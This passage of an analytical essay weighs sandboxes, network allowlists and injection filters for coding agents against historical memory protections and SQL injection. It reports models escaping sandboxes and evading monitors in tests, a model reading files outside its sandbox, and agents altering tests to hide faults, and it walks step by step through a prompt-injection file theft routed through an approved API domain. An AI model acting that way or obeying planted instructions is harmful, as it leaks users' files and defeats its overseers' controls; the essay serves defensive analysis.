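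Better training might make such behaviour rare. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newest Mythos model tries to leave its sandbox less often in controlled tests. The Fable 5.1 card had already reported a large drop between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. These are real improvements in how models tend to behave, but a model's ability to evade controls can grow at the same time. In some of the Fable 5.1 card's tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. An outside partner also caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, and then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same flaw, which Anthropic's internal tests had missed.

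Another objection is that computer security has always had to deal with insiders. David C suggests treating an agent as a "confused deputy", the traditional name for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit its privileges and expect it to be tricked.

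This objection is sound, but it supports limits on file and network access, which apply to insiders as well as outsiders. W^X, signing and CFI do not stop an insider who uses normal commands. In the phishing exercise, blocking Claude from either reading the credentials file or contacting an outside address would have prevented the leak.

Tracking where instructions came from doesn't solve the problem either. In the phishing exercise, the instructions would have been labeled as coming from the user. A system with several agents can also lose the label. One agent might read a hostile web page and pass a summary to another, which gives the summary more weight than the page because it came from an agent. Anthropic warns that an injection can gain authority this way.

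### A leak that broke no rule

The network limit that would have stopped the phishing exercise can fail too. Claude Cowork lets the code in its virtual machine contact only approved internet domains. One of these has to be `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed how to steal files through it:

1. The attacker gets a malicious file into the folder the user shares with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and an API key, a secret string that identifies the attacker's own Anthropic account.
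2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. It opens other files in the folder, which it has permission to do.
4. It sends them to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
5. The proxy checks the destination, finds it on the approved list and forwards the request. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The rule about domains permitted the theft, and Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly". Nothing escaped from the virtual machine, and no process ran code it wasn't allowed to run.

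Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on the list as permission to use every function the domain offers. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Approving `api.anthropic.com` had therefore allowed files to be uploaded to anyone's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks to the server like one from any other customer.

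For the repair job, installing the date package requires access to the npm registry, which also accepts uploads. A hostile install hook could bundle the project's files into a new package and publish it with the attacker's credentials. A proxy could allow only downloads, but it would have to inspect the encrypted traffic to distinguish them from uploads. Even then, a program could hide a short secret in the name of a package it asks to download.

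The Cowork rule was too broad, and Anthropic's repair closed the route for every attacker. But someone had to find the route first, and each approved service has functions that the people who approved it may never have used. Logs are of little help because, as Anthropic notes, they show only a successful, authorised request once a poisoned result has misled an agent.

Ordinary programs have the same weakness to a lesser degree. CFI would not have stopped the Heartbleed leak either, because the leak didn't violate the program's control flow, but Heartbleed depended on a programming error that developers could correct. In the Cowork case, reading files and contacting the service were both normal parts of the job. Most of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' collection of user reports also came from permitted commands, usually with no attacker involved.

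### What controls can do without judging purpose

Defenders of the analogy can point out that memory protections don't judge a program's purpose either. The NX bit treats helpful and harmful programs the same way. W^X was still worth having, because it blocked one class of attack and forced any change from data to code to go through a system call that the kernel can deny.

The history of memory attacks supports this reply. Pant and colleagues describe about three decades of partial remedies, beginning with safer library functions. In 1998, StackGuard added a secret value next to each return address so that a change to the value would reveal an overflow. Random memory layouts, the NX bit and CFI followed, and then languages such as Rust that prevent the errors. Each remedy left some attacks possible, but together they made attacks much harder. By that standard, a control for agents can be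 useful without recognising a bad intention or stopping every attack.

The comparison holds best at the level of the operating system. Generated code opens files, makes network connections and starts processes like any other code, and Anthropic argues that this is why mature containment tools work. Keeping a credential out of the sandbox blocks a class of attack, as the NX bit does, whether a stranger, a deceived user or the model is responsible for the code. There are also only a few places to check: the kernel, the network proxy and the point where files leave the workspace.

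The comparison is weaker for filters that read text. After W^X, attackers couldn't succeed just by rewriting the machine code they injected. They had to learn to reuse code already in memory, a technique that took years of research to develop fully. An attacker facing a filter for injected instructions may only need to rephrase a sentence, and David C notes that the number of possible phrasings is unlimited. Filters and probes reduce the attack success rate, as the Gray Swan tests show, but they don't eliminate this class of attack.

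Restrictions also interfere more with the work of coding agents than with that of ordinary programs. Almost no ordinary program needed to execute its own input, so OpenBSD's users hardly noticed W^X. Coding agents need the abilities that attackers exploit, and *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) points out that each added ability gives attackers another way in. A team can remove access the agent doesn't need for a particular job, such as publishing credentials during a repair, but the agent must still be able to edit the function it is repairing.

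The comparison with operating-system protections fails inside the workspace. An agent uses the same tool, file and system call whether it changes a test to fix it or to hide a fault, so no rule about execution can permit one and refuse the other. To distinguish them, a check would need a specification of what the test should establish, which most coding tasks lack.

The last precedent, SQL injection, is less encouraging. Attackers discovered it in the 1990s, and by its peak around 2010, many websites depended on unprotected databases. According to David C, safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins, even though a complete technical fix existed. Prompt injection has no such fix, so David C advises against using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. In the repair job, whether that risk is tolerable depends mostly on what the agent can access.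 If a hostile report leads the agent to write a bad patch in a sandbox without credentials, a reviewer has a chance to reject it. If the agent also holds the key for publishing the project, the patch could reach everyone who installs the next release.
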